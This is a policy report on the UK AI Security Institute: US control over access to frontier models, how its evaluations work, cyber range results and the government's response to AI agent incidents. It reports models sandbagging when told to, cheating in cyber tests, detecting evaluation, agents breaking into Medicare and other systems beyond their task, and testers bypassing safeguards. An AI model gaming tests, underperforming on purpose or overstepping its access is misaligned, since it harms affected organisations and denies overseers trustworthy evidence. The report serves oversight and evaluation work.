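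In his October speech, Narayan said the Institute would take a significant role in shaping a common understanding of technical standards during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Developers have more reason to accept tests if several governments ask for the same ones, but the G20 includes the United States and China, so its members are unlikely to agree quickly.

### How Washington came to control access

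During 2026 the US government became much more involved in deciding who could use new American models, beginning with testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In June the US government went further when the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, issued a directive barring foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) attributes the directive to concern that people could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that Downing Street was lobbying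 the White House for a British exemption. The restrictions were temporary.

Within two weeks of the directive, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary process" in which laboratories would share models with the government 30 days before wider release, and had ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* noted that the process did not yet exist and that co-operation in the meantime did not "seem all that voluntary". By July, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the administration was dictating which companies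 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model that specialises in cyber security and the life sciences. The company offers it only to approved organisations because it has looser safeguards than a public model. The Financial Times reported that the Institute did not get access, although similar American organisations did (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out. The company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic.

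The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, made the request. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Reuters reported that the request came amid wider concern in Washington about the cyber risks of more capable models (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

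A government that expects a model to find serious flaws in its networks has good reason to want those flaws fixed before more people can use the model. It is less clear why the UK, a close ally with the best-funded testing body, should have to wait, since that body's findings would help with the repairs.

The official also described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but events earlier in the month only partly fit that description. In the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jones reports that OpenAI itself put Astra in its "critical" category for cyber capability. Either American officials had already finished with Astra, or they did not apply the policy evenly.

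By the time of Politico's report, OpenAI and Anthropic had launched further models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, the Institute can test it as an ordinary customer, but it can no longer have faults repaired before launch and cannot switch the safeguards off.

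### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), carrying Reuters' account, treated this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan and describes the original request as an order. Most other reports call it a request, and no formal directive like the one in June is known. Companies may have cared little about the difference after seeing the administration cut off two of Anthropic's models that summer.

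The next day Narayan (2026) gave the British government's account in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament. He said the government had worked with the laboratories and the US government over the previous few weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. He said the Institute's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

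The word "retain" overstated the continuity of access, since the Institute had gone without at least one important model. The only model Narayan named came from Google DeepMind, but the request Politico uncovered concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Butcher says the restored access covers all three companies. Narayan did not say in his statement whether the Institute had received Mythos 5.1, or whether the tests of Gemini 4 Argon began before its release.

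Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least 40 days, counting from the launch. When they write in November that the Institute's operating model "has been under threat", they mean that it is built around early access that nobody is obliged to give. That access always depended on the companies' goodwill, and since September it has also depended on the US government's consent. They conclude that the Institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, even though its access has resumed.

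### Chinese and open-weight models

The agreements described so far cover few developers outside the West. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek did not. For a Chinese signatory, the "home government" mentioned in the commitments is China's. To carry out Kyle's 2025 instruction to test models from any country, the Institute therefore depends largely on what Chinese developers choose to publish.

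The Institute can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, run it on its own computers, remove its safeguards and study it for as long as it likes. In some respects this is better access than American companies offer. But the Institute gets the model on the same day as everyone else, including criminals, when it is too late to act on a bad result. Open-weight models catch up with closed American models within months, so early tests of the closed models are also the Institute's best warning of what will soon be freely available.

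The American review process has a similar gap. It applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), although American companies such as Meta and Nvidia also work on open ones.

### The case for and against voluntary access

Voluntary access has let the Institute work quickly. It was testing models within a year of its creation, when a bill to require access would still have been in preparation. It could also ask for new kinds of access as its methods improved.

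The arrangement may also make companies more open, because the Institute cannot fine them. A developer that shows unfinished work to a regulator with that power risks creating evidence for a fine, so its lawyers will want to limit what it hands over. Anthropic gave the Institute Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and after the Institute published an embarrassing report on the results, the company published its own. A legal duty to submit models would not by itself produce that kind of co-operation, since a company could submit only what the law requires.

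But the Institute cannot independently check how open a company is being. It sees the models that developers offer and may not know about those they keep back. The incentives to withhold a model are also strongest when testing matters most. A company under pressure to launch ahead of a rival has the most to lose from a delay, and a model with exceptional hacking ability, such as Mythos 5.1, is the kind that a foreign government will most want to control. Even the Conservative government that set up this system accepted in February 2024 that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities, Computer Weekly reported.

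A British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not offering this one there. If a company planned to sell a model in both the UK and the US, a legal duty to allow testing would give it a reason to resist the White House, but it might delay the British launch instead, which is the outcome Reynolds fears. A legal duty would be more useful against the problem MPs described in 2024, when companies that wanted British customers were slow to give the Institute access and no foreign government was blocking it.

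Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to depend less on early access. They propose that it help British testing firms meet a recognised standard and lead research on how to verify developers' claims and trace the actions of AI agents. They argue that an institute outside both AI superpowers could act as an honest broker between them. Such work needs less permission from Washington, but ministers would not learn from it what the next American model can do before its release.

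## What the Institute's tests measure and what they have changed

A company that agrees to a test gives the Institute's staff a model and limited time to study it. The staff have to turn a general worry, such as whether the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, into something they can measure.

### How an evaluation works

The Institute's testers start from a threat, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. They cannot let a model carry out a real attack, so they set tasks that need the same skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking over a simulated network. They also need a human baseline to interpret the scores. The Institute had people with PhDs or similar experience answer the same science questions as the models, and experts estimated how long each cyber task would take a skilled person.

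A model may solve a task once and fail at the next attempt, so the testers repeat each task. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute's first public summary of its results, models usually made ten attempts. A model that succeeds three times out of ten scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across all tasks. The Institute gives the uncertainty as a standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores and n is the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the standard error would be 0.08, or eight percentage points, so a five-point gap between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

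The formula accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but it cannot show whether the tasks resemble a real attack. The testers have to judge that, as well as how much risk a capability creates. That risk depends on who can use the model, what those people want and how well their targets defend themselves.

### Four kinds of test

Cyber tests are the easiest to mark. In a "capture the flag" task, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a program checks the answer. The Institute sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need, from technical beginner to expert with at least ten years in the field. In the December 2025 report, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the Institute also tested the first model able to complete any expert-level task. The length of task that models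 could complete in half of their attempts was doubling roughly every eight months.

To test longer attacks, the Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link many steps together. The models of 2025 struggled with these. In one range, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

The chemistry and biology tests cover knowledge and practical help, because testers can't ask a model to make a biological weapon and see whether it works. The Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored roughly 61% in biology, about 60% higher than the experts' score. They did even better at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. Other AI models mark many of these answers, and their mistakes add to the uncertainty.

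Because knowledge matters less if an amateur cannot use it, the Institute also runs uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean success for slightly more than half of the AI group. Uplift studies are closer to the real threat than written exams are, but they need so many volunteers and so much time that testers could hardly run one in the few days before a launch.

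Autonomy tests measure what a model can do without supervision. Some cover ordinary software work, where by mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40% of tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Others cover the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing time. On 11 simplified versions of these tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The Institute had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted.

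Another set of autonomy tests examines what models tend to do when nobody has told them to misbehave. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install.

Safeguard tests measure how much effort testers acting as attackers need to get a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. By December 2025 the Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the effort required had grown. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

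Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. Protection was often much weaker for other subjects, and weaker still for open-weight models. Safeguards also did not improve automatically as models became more capable. The Institute found that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The rest seemed to depend mostly on how much effort each company had put into its defences.

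### A test in full: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the Institute published its results later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Institute had in mind an attacker who gets into a company's network and leaves a model to take over the rest.

The testers first measured separate skills, giving the model five attempts at each of the harder capture-the-flag tasks and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

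The Institute then tested Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

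Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. This uncertainty hardly affects the main finding, because the test showed that success was possible, and a criminal who can run a model repeatedly needs only one success.

The artificial conditions matter more, because the network had no defenders watching it and few of the tools that real companies use to stop intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack the industrial ones.

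The Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not be sure about well-defended ones. This was a fair reading of the evidence, and it meant that the next test should use well-defended networks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This suggested that the advance was not unique to Anthropic. In May the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because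 no model had done it before.

### A harder network

The Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a range designed to address some of these weaknesses. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and separate systems for administrators. Unlike The Last Ones, it was built without a deliberately planted route in.

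The Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, telling each only to gain control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

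GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Institute's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Many headlines instead used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared that time with the five months spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

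Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence than three out of ten. The same calculation puts the true success rate at about 74% or higher under these conditions. The testers were also struck that the models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

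The test had faults, and most of them made the attack easier. A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The testers had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. Nobody was watching for intruders. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The Institute plans to run future tests both from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, to measure the two stages separately.

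Despite these faults, Zero Energy shows rapid progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network with the same advantages. Zero Energy does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could avoid detection by a company's security staff.

### How quickly the figures dated

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered models released up to October 2025. Within a year, the Institute's later work had superseded most of the report's cyber figures.

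| Measure | Trends Report, December 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks | First model to complete any | 73% success for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| Long simulated attacks | Models seldom got far | GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in all 12 runs (December 2026) |
| Doubling time for the length of cyber tasks | About eight months | "Every few months", and getting faster (May 2026) |
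| Lag of open models behind closed ones | Four to eight months in general ability | Four to seven months in cyber ability (July 2026) |

The two figures for the lag come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. However, the Institute's own cyber tests found that the lag had narrowed since 2025.

The Institute has continued to track how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the leading American closed models. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed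 the Institute's hardest range. The lag had therefore held roughly steady, but anyone could now download a model with the cyber skills of a leading closed model from the summer.

The Institute has published fewer updates to its chemistry and biology scores. Its October 2026 work in this field was about safeguards. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the benefit.

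### What the tests changed

Ministers say the tests make products safer. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), states that the Institute is "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before many people use their systems. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings help companies decide whether and how to release a model. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that testing had uncovered "a large number" of vulnerabilities.

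None of these statements gives a figure that an outsider could check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the Institute has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" in tests before release, and cite the annual report of DSIT, the Institute's former department. The opening summary of that report (DSIT, 2026) gives the number of models tested and the number of technical staff, and mentions access agreements with the main developers, all of which are measures of activity. In its account of its performance, the department names the publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as the Institute's key achievement of the year.

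The developers have provided better evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which had led to fixes. Anthropic reported that a discovery by government testers had prompted it to restructure its safeguards. Both companies gain from appearing co-operative, but they had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products.

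The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute tested an unreleased version from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November and later told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber help and extra vetting for customers who want fuller access. The Institute's results may have influenced these measures, but the system card came out only four days after testing ended, and OpenAI may have planned the safeguards already.

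System cards seldom show which changes followed from the Institute's tests. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external safeguard testing, followed by repairs and checks that old weaknesses have not returned. But it discusses outside testers as a group, so readers cannot tell which repairs resulted from the Institute's work.

No published account shows a developer delaying a release because of the Institute's results. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, but it announced the model before the Institute published anything about it, and it had its own evidence of the model's hacking ability. The Institute may have affected decisions in private, but neither it nor the developers have given details.

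The tests have had clearer effects inside government. When the Zero Energy results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks. The Institute also had to change its own practice after Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during the exercise the Institute reported in August. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how they designed them. The Institute resumed most testing around the beginning of October.

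### What the tests can miss

Short testing periods tend to make models look weaker than they are. The Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, and the median run by its predecessor took almost two days. Testers can run many copies at once, but they also need time to learn how to get the best from a model. A criminal can spend months improving the tools and instructions around a released model. When the Institute's staff spent two weeks doing this with a leading model, in an experiment for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

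The amount of computing allowed has a similar effect. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the Institute's advice against reading a cyber score without knowing how much computing the testers allowed. Such limits also complicate comparisons between models. The Institute noted that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

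A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. If it deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, a developer could release it without proper safeguards. The Institute confirmed that some models can sandbag when told to, and subtly enough to escape detection. It then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote while reasoning, so it would have missed any model that sandbagged without writing that it intended to.

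Later work gave more reason for caution. In April 2026 the Institute placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the Institute's name, the identity of one of its staff and some of its research history. In July the Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, for instance by exploiting a fault in the test software. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less skilled. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did as well as count its successes.

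Safer tests can be less realistic. The Institute gave agents internet access in the Mythos 5 exercise because a real attacker would have it. It later kept Zero Energy offline, which protected outsiders but left the models without a tool that criminals can use.

The public sees only part of the evidence. Until December 2025 the Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Institute has good reason to withhold the details of dangerous tasks, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* also leaves out the names of models and companies. A hospital choosing between two products therefore could not learn from it which one had safeguards that an expert overcame in ten minutes. In 2026 the Institute published far more results about named models, especially on cyber attacks.

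Companies do not have to act on any test score, because neither Parliament nor the Institute has set a pass mark. The nearest equivalents are the thresholds companies set for themselves. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in its own safety framework, and the Institute found that the Zero Energy results supported that rating. The Institute published this finding about two weeks after the model went on sale.

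## The cyber and intelligence agencies, and planning for AI agent incidents

The Institute can show that a model can take over a company's network, but defending real networks is mainly the job of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also helps victims of serious attacks. In 2026 the two bodies began planning for a newer problem, AI agents that cause harm without anyone telling them to.

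### The NCSC and GCHQ

The NCSC opened in October 2016 and brought together several government cyber security teams. It is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. GCHQ learns in secret how hostile states get into networks, and the NCSC can turn some of that knowledge into public warnings.

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ two main functions. GCHQ may monitor or interfere with communications and equipment, but only for national security, the country's economic well-being, or the prevention and detection of serious crime. It may also advise on how to protect information. Parliament widened the advisory function in 2016, so GCHQ can now help companies and the general public as well as the government and armed forces. The NCSC works mostly under the advisory function.

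The Act does not let the NCSC inspect a company, demand its records or fine it. Under the NIS regime, GCHQ acts as the national incident response team, while sector regulators enforce the duties. This separation encourages victims to be frank about their mistakes, just as developers may be more open with an Institute that cannot fine them. In 2023 the NCSC agreed with the Information Commissioner that it would not share what a victim had told it in confidence without first asking for the victim's consent.

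But organisations can ignore the NCSC's advice. In November 2026, the NCSC complained in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses. It expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Its advice is harder to ignore in essential services, where regulators use its assessment framework to judge how well a company protects itself.

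### Who works with the Institute

The NCSC is the Institute's main partner on cyber attacks. It has reviewed the Zero Energy range and worked with the Institute on using AI to find flaws in government software.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research studies how hostile states might use AI against Britain or attack AI systems, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. The government announced it in November 2024 with about £8 million of initial funding. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast.

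The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also belongs to the partnership and works with the Institute on the risks of frontier AI. It researches defences against chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. Few people outside such laboratories can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon.

The Home Office works with the Institute through the criminal misuse team. It oversees policing and proposes changes to criminal law, so it can act on the team's findings in ways the Institute cannot. If the team found that fraudsters were using a new kind of voice-cloning tool, for example, the Home Office could alert police forces or propose a new offence.

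MI5 has a less defined role. Its director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that MI5, GCHQ and the Institute were all thinking about the risks of AI systems escaping human control. He said it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, though he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. The Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism and sabotage. That general duty seems broad enough to cover a dangerous AI system with no human directing it, but MI5's experience is in investigating people.

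Staff also move between the agencies and the Institute, and Adam Beaumont has moved in both directions. Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the Institute. These links help the Institute use secret knowledge about attackers, but they may also make it harder for outsiders to tell what it is free to publish. Peter Kyle promised in his February 2025 statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that Britain would share the Institute's research with its allies, though some of it will be too sensitive to share more widely.

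The Ministry of Defence has its own rules for the AI it uses. It adopted five ethical principles in 2022, including reliability and human responsibility for AI systems, and in November 2024 it issued a directive, JSP 936, on how to apply them. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life, and each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. The ministry also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. The directive is internal policy, so ministers can change it without Parliament. The law of armed conflict applies regardless of the policy. The Institute has no role in approving military systems.

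### The agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics accessed files on an Australian government site for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as one of a series of cases in which frontier models hacked organisations during testing. The others include a case involving Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and the Institute's own exercise with Mythos 5, which it reported in August.

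An agent can cause this kind of trouble without a malicious user. If it is blocked while pursuing a legitimate goal, it may break in simply to finish the task. The organisation it breaks into may not notice, or may mistake the agent for an ordinary hacker. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the Medicare incident "took months to be detected and disclosed".

ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in the Institute's exercise. It adds that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are very capable. This advice is useful in an office where an agent sends a suspicious email, but harder to follow when an agent takes hundreds of actions while its supervisor is away.

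### The NCSC's advice on agents

The NCSC had begun to advise on agents before most of these incidents became public. On 1 May, it and the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. They also suggested considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. In its own advice that month, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

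The NCSC issued more detailed guidance on 20 August, after the Institute's report that month. The NCSC cited several recent cases of "unsanctioned or unintended activity" by AI systems, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). Under the guidance, an organisation should start by deciding how much freedom an agent needs. Heaton describes three levels: the agent only makes suggestions, it acts once a person approves each step, or it acts alone. The more freedom an agent has, the stronger the other controls must be.

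Those controls limit what an agent can do if it makes a bad decision. The NCSC recommends sandboxing, or running the agent in a closed environment with access only to what it needs. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can trace its actions and withdraw its access without disrupting the rest. Organisations should also monitor agents and be able to shut them down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

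The NCSC also warns against relying on a model's built-in safety features, and the Institute's safeguard tests support this warning. A properly set up sandbox still helps if the model misbehaves. But each restriction makes an agent less useful, and a company that bought one to save time may not want an employee to approve every step. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists threat modelling, or working out in advance how someone might misuse or attack the system, among the NCSC's recommendations. The NCSC plans to replace this interim guidance with a formal version.

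### The package of 12 October 2026

The government gave its main response on 12 October, in a speech by Narayan at Imperial College London and a written statement he made to Parliament (HCWS357). Narayan wrote that Britain must prepare for "serious incidents" in which agents behave unexpectedly or "act beyond their instructions". He argued that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He did not name the Medicare or Wikimedia cases in the statement.

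The statement covered five areas of work:

- The Institute had begun testing the latest models.
- Departments would make more use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in their own systems.
- Officials would plan how to respond when an AI agent causes serious harm.
- Ministers would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help to verify claims about AI systems.

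In the speech, Narayan compared this work to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports his case for expert institutions, but the factory inspectors also had legal powers to enter mills and enforce the rules. His package lacked such powers, and neither the Institute nor the NCSC can enter an AI laboratory without an invitation.

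### Finding flaws in government software

The most developed part of the package built on two pilots. According to Narayan's statement, the pilots had together used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories (stores of software code) across 18 departments.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes the first pilot. GC3 was a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT. For a month it held weekly hackathons at which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to examine code the government had already published. Specialists from the Institute and the NCSC took part. The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on running the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

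One team used six AI stages in sequence, each checking and challenging the work of the one before, and a person then verified every result. Another team ran ordinary scanning software, then had AI models investigate whether an attacker could combine the flaws it found. The models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

One of the flaws was in software behind an important government digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change to the code, and an automated system would run part of the comment as a program. An attacker might have used this to steal passwords and alter the software. GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited this or any other flaw, and departments fixed all the critical ones.

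The totals are less dramatic than they look, because some of the 407 findings concerned weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected against in other ways. In its press release, the Cabinet Office called the combined total "potential" vulnerabilities. The first pilot covered only public code, so GC3 planned to extend the second to private systems. The Institute separately spent two weeks testing whether models could find faults in its own cloud systems (AISI, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*).

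The models found possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and GC3 concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". A repair can break a service that people depend on, so staff must test it and choose when to install it. In a September NCSC blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes a security researcher's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems". Defenders have to persuade other people to act, while an attacker's problems are mostly technical. The government has made some progress. Narayan said in his speech that its central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

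GC3 also found that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. Many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when teams had designed the process carefully. If the US government again restricted foreign access to leading American models, as it did in June, the programme could therefore probably continue with other models, at least for scanning code.

### Planning for an agent that causes harm

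The plans for agent incidents were at a much earlier stage. In his statement, Narayan promised to "establish a specialist capability" to respond to major incidents, but he also wrote that the government was "taking the first steps" and developing its plans with the NCSC, the cyber department DCMS and the Institute. He did not say which body would lead or when the plans would be ready, and he announced no new powers.

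He did say that responders must quickly find out what has gone wrong, contain the risk and help those affected. An agent complicates each of these tasks. Suppose a company's agent breaks into three suppliers' systems while trying to fill an order. The suppliers would see three separate attacks, and only the company or the model's developer might have the records that connect them. Responders would also need to know whether other copies of the agent were doing the same thing. The NCSC knows how to investigate networks and the Institute knows how models behave, so they would probably need to work together from the first hours.

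Time is the other difficulty. The Cabinet Office expects that an incident could develop "quicker and wider" than the ones governments normally deal with. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity software, told Muncaster that lawmakers should consider kill switches in the bill because everyone wants "a 'big red button'" for rogue agents. A kill switch works only if someone knows which agent to stop and controls the computers it runs on.

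Narayan also wanted to learn from near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing serious harm. For instance, an agent might leave its test environment and cause no harm only because an engineer happened to spot it. Airlines report near misses so that others can avoid the same mistake, and the government was considering a similar approach for AI in essential services. Baker argued that the value of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. She also said it must come with better monitoring, because organisations cannot report incidents they have not noticed. The bill gained a clause on AI agents later in October.

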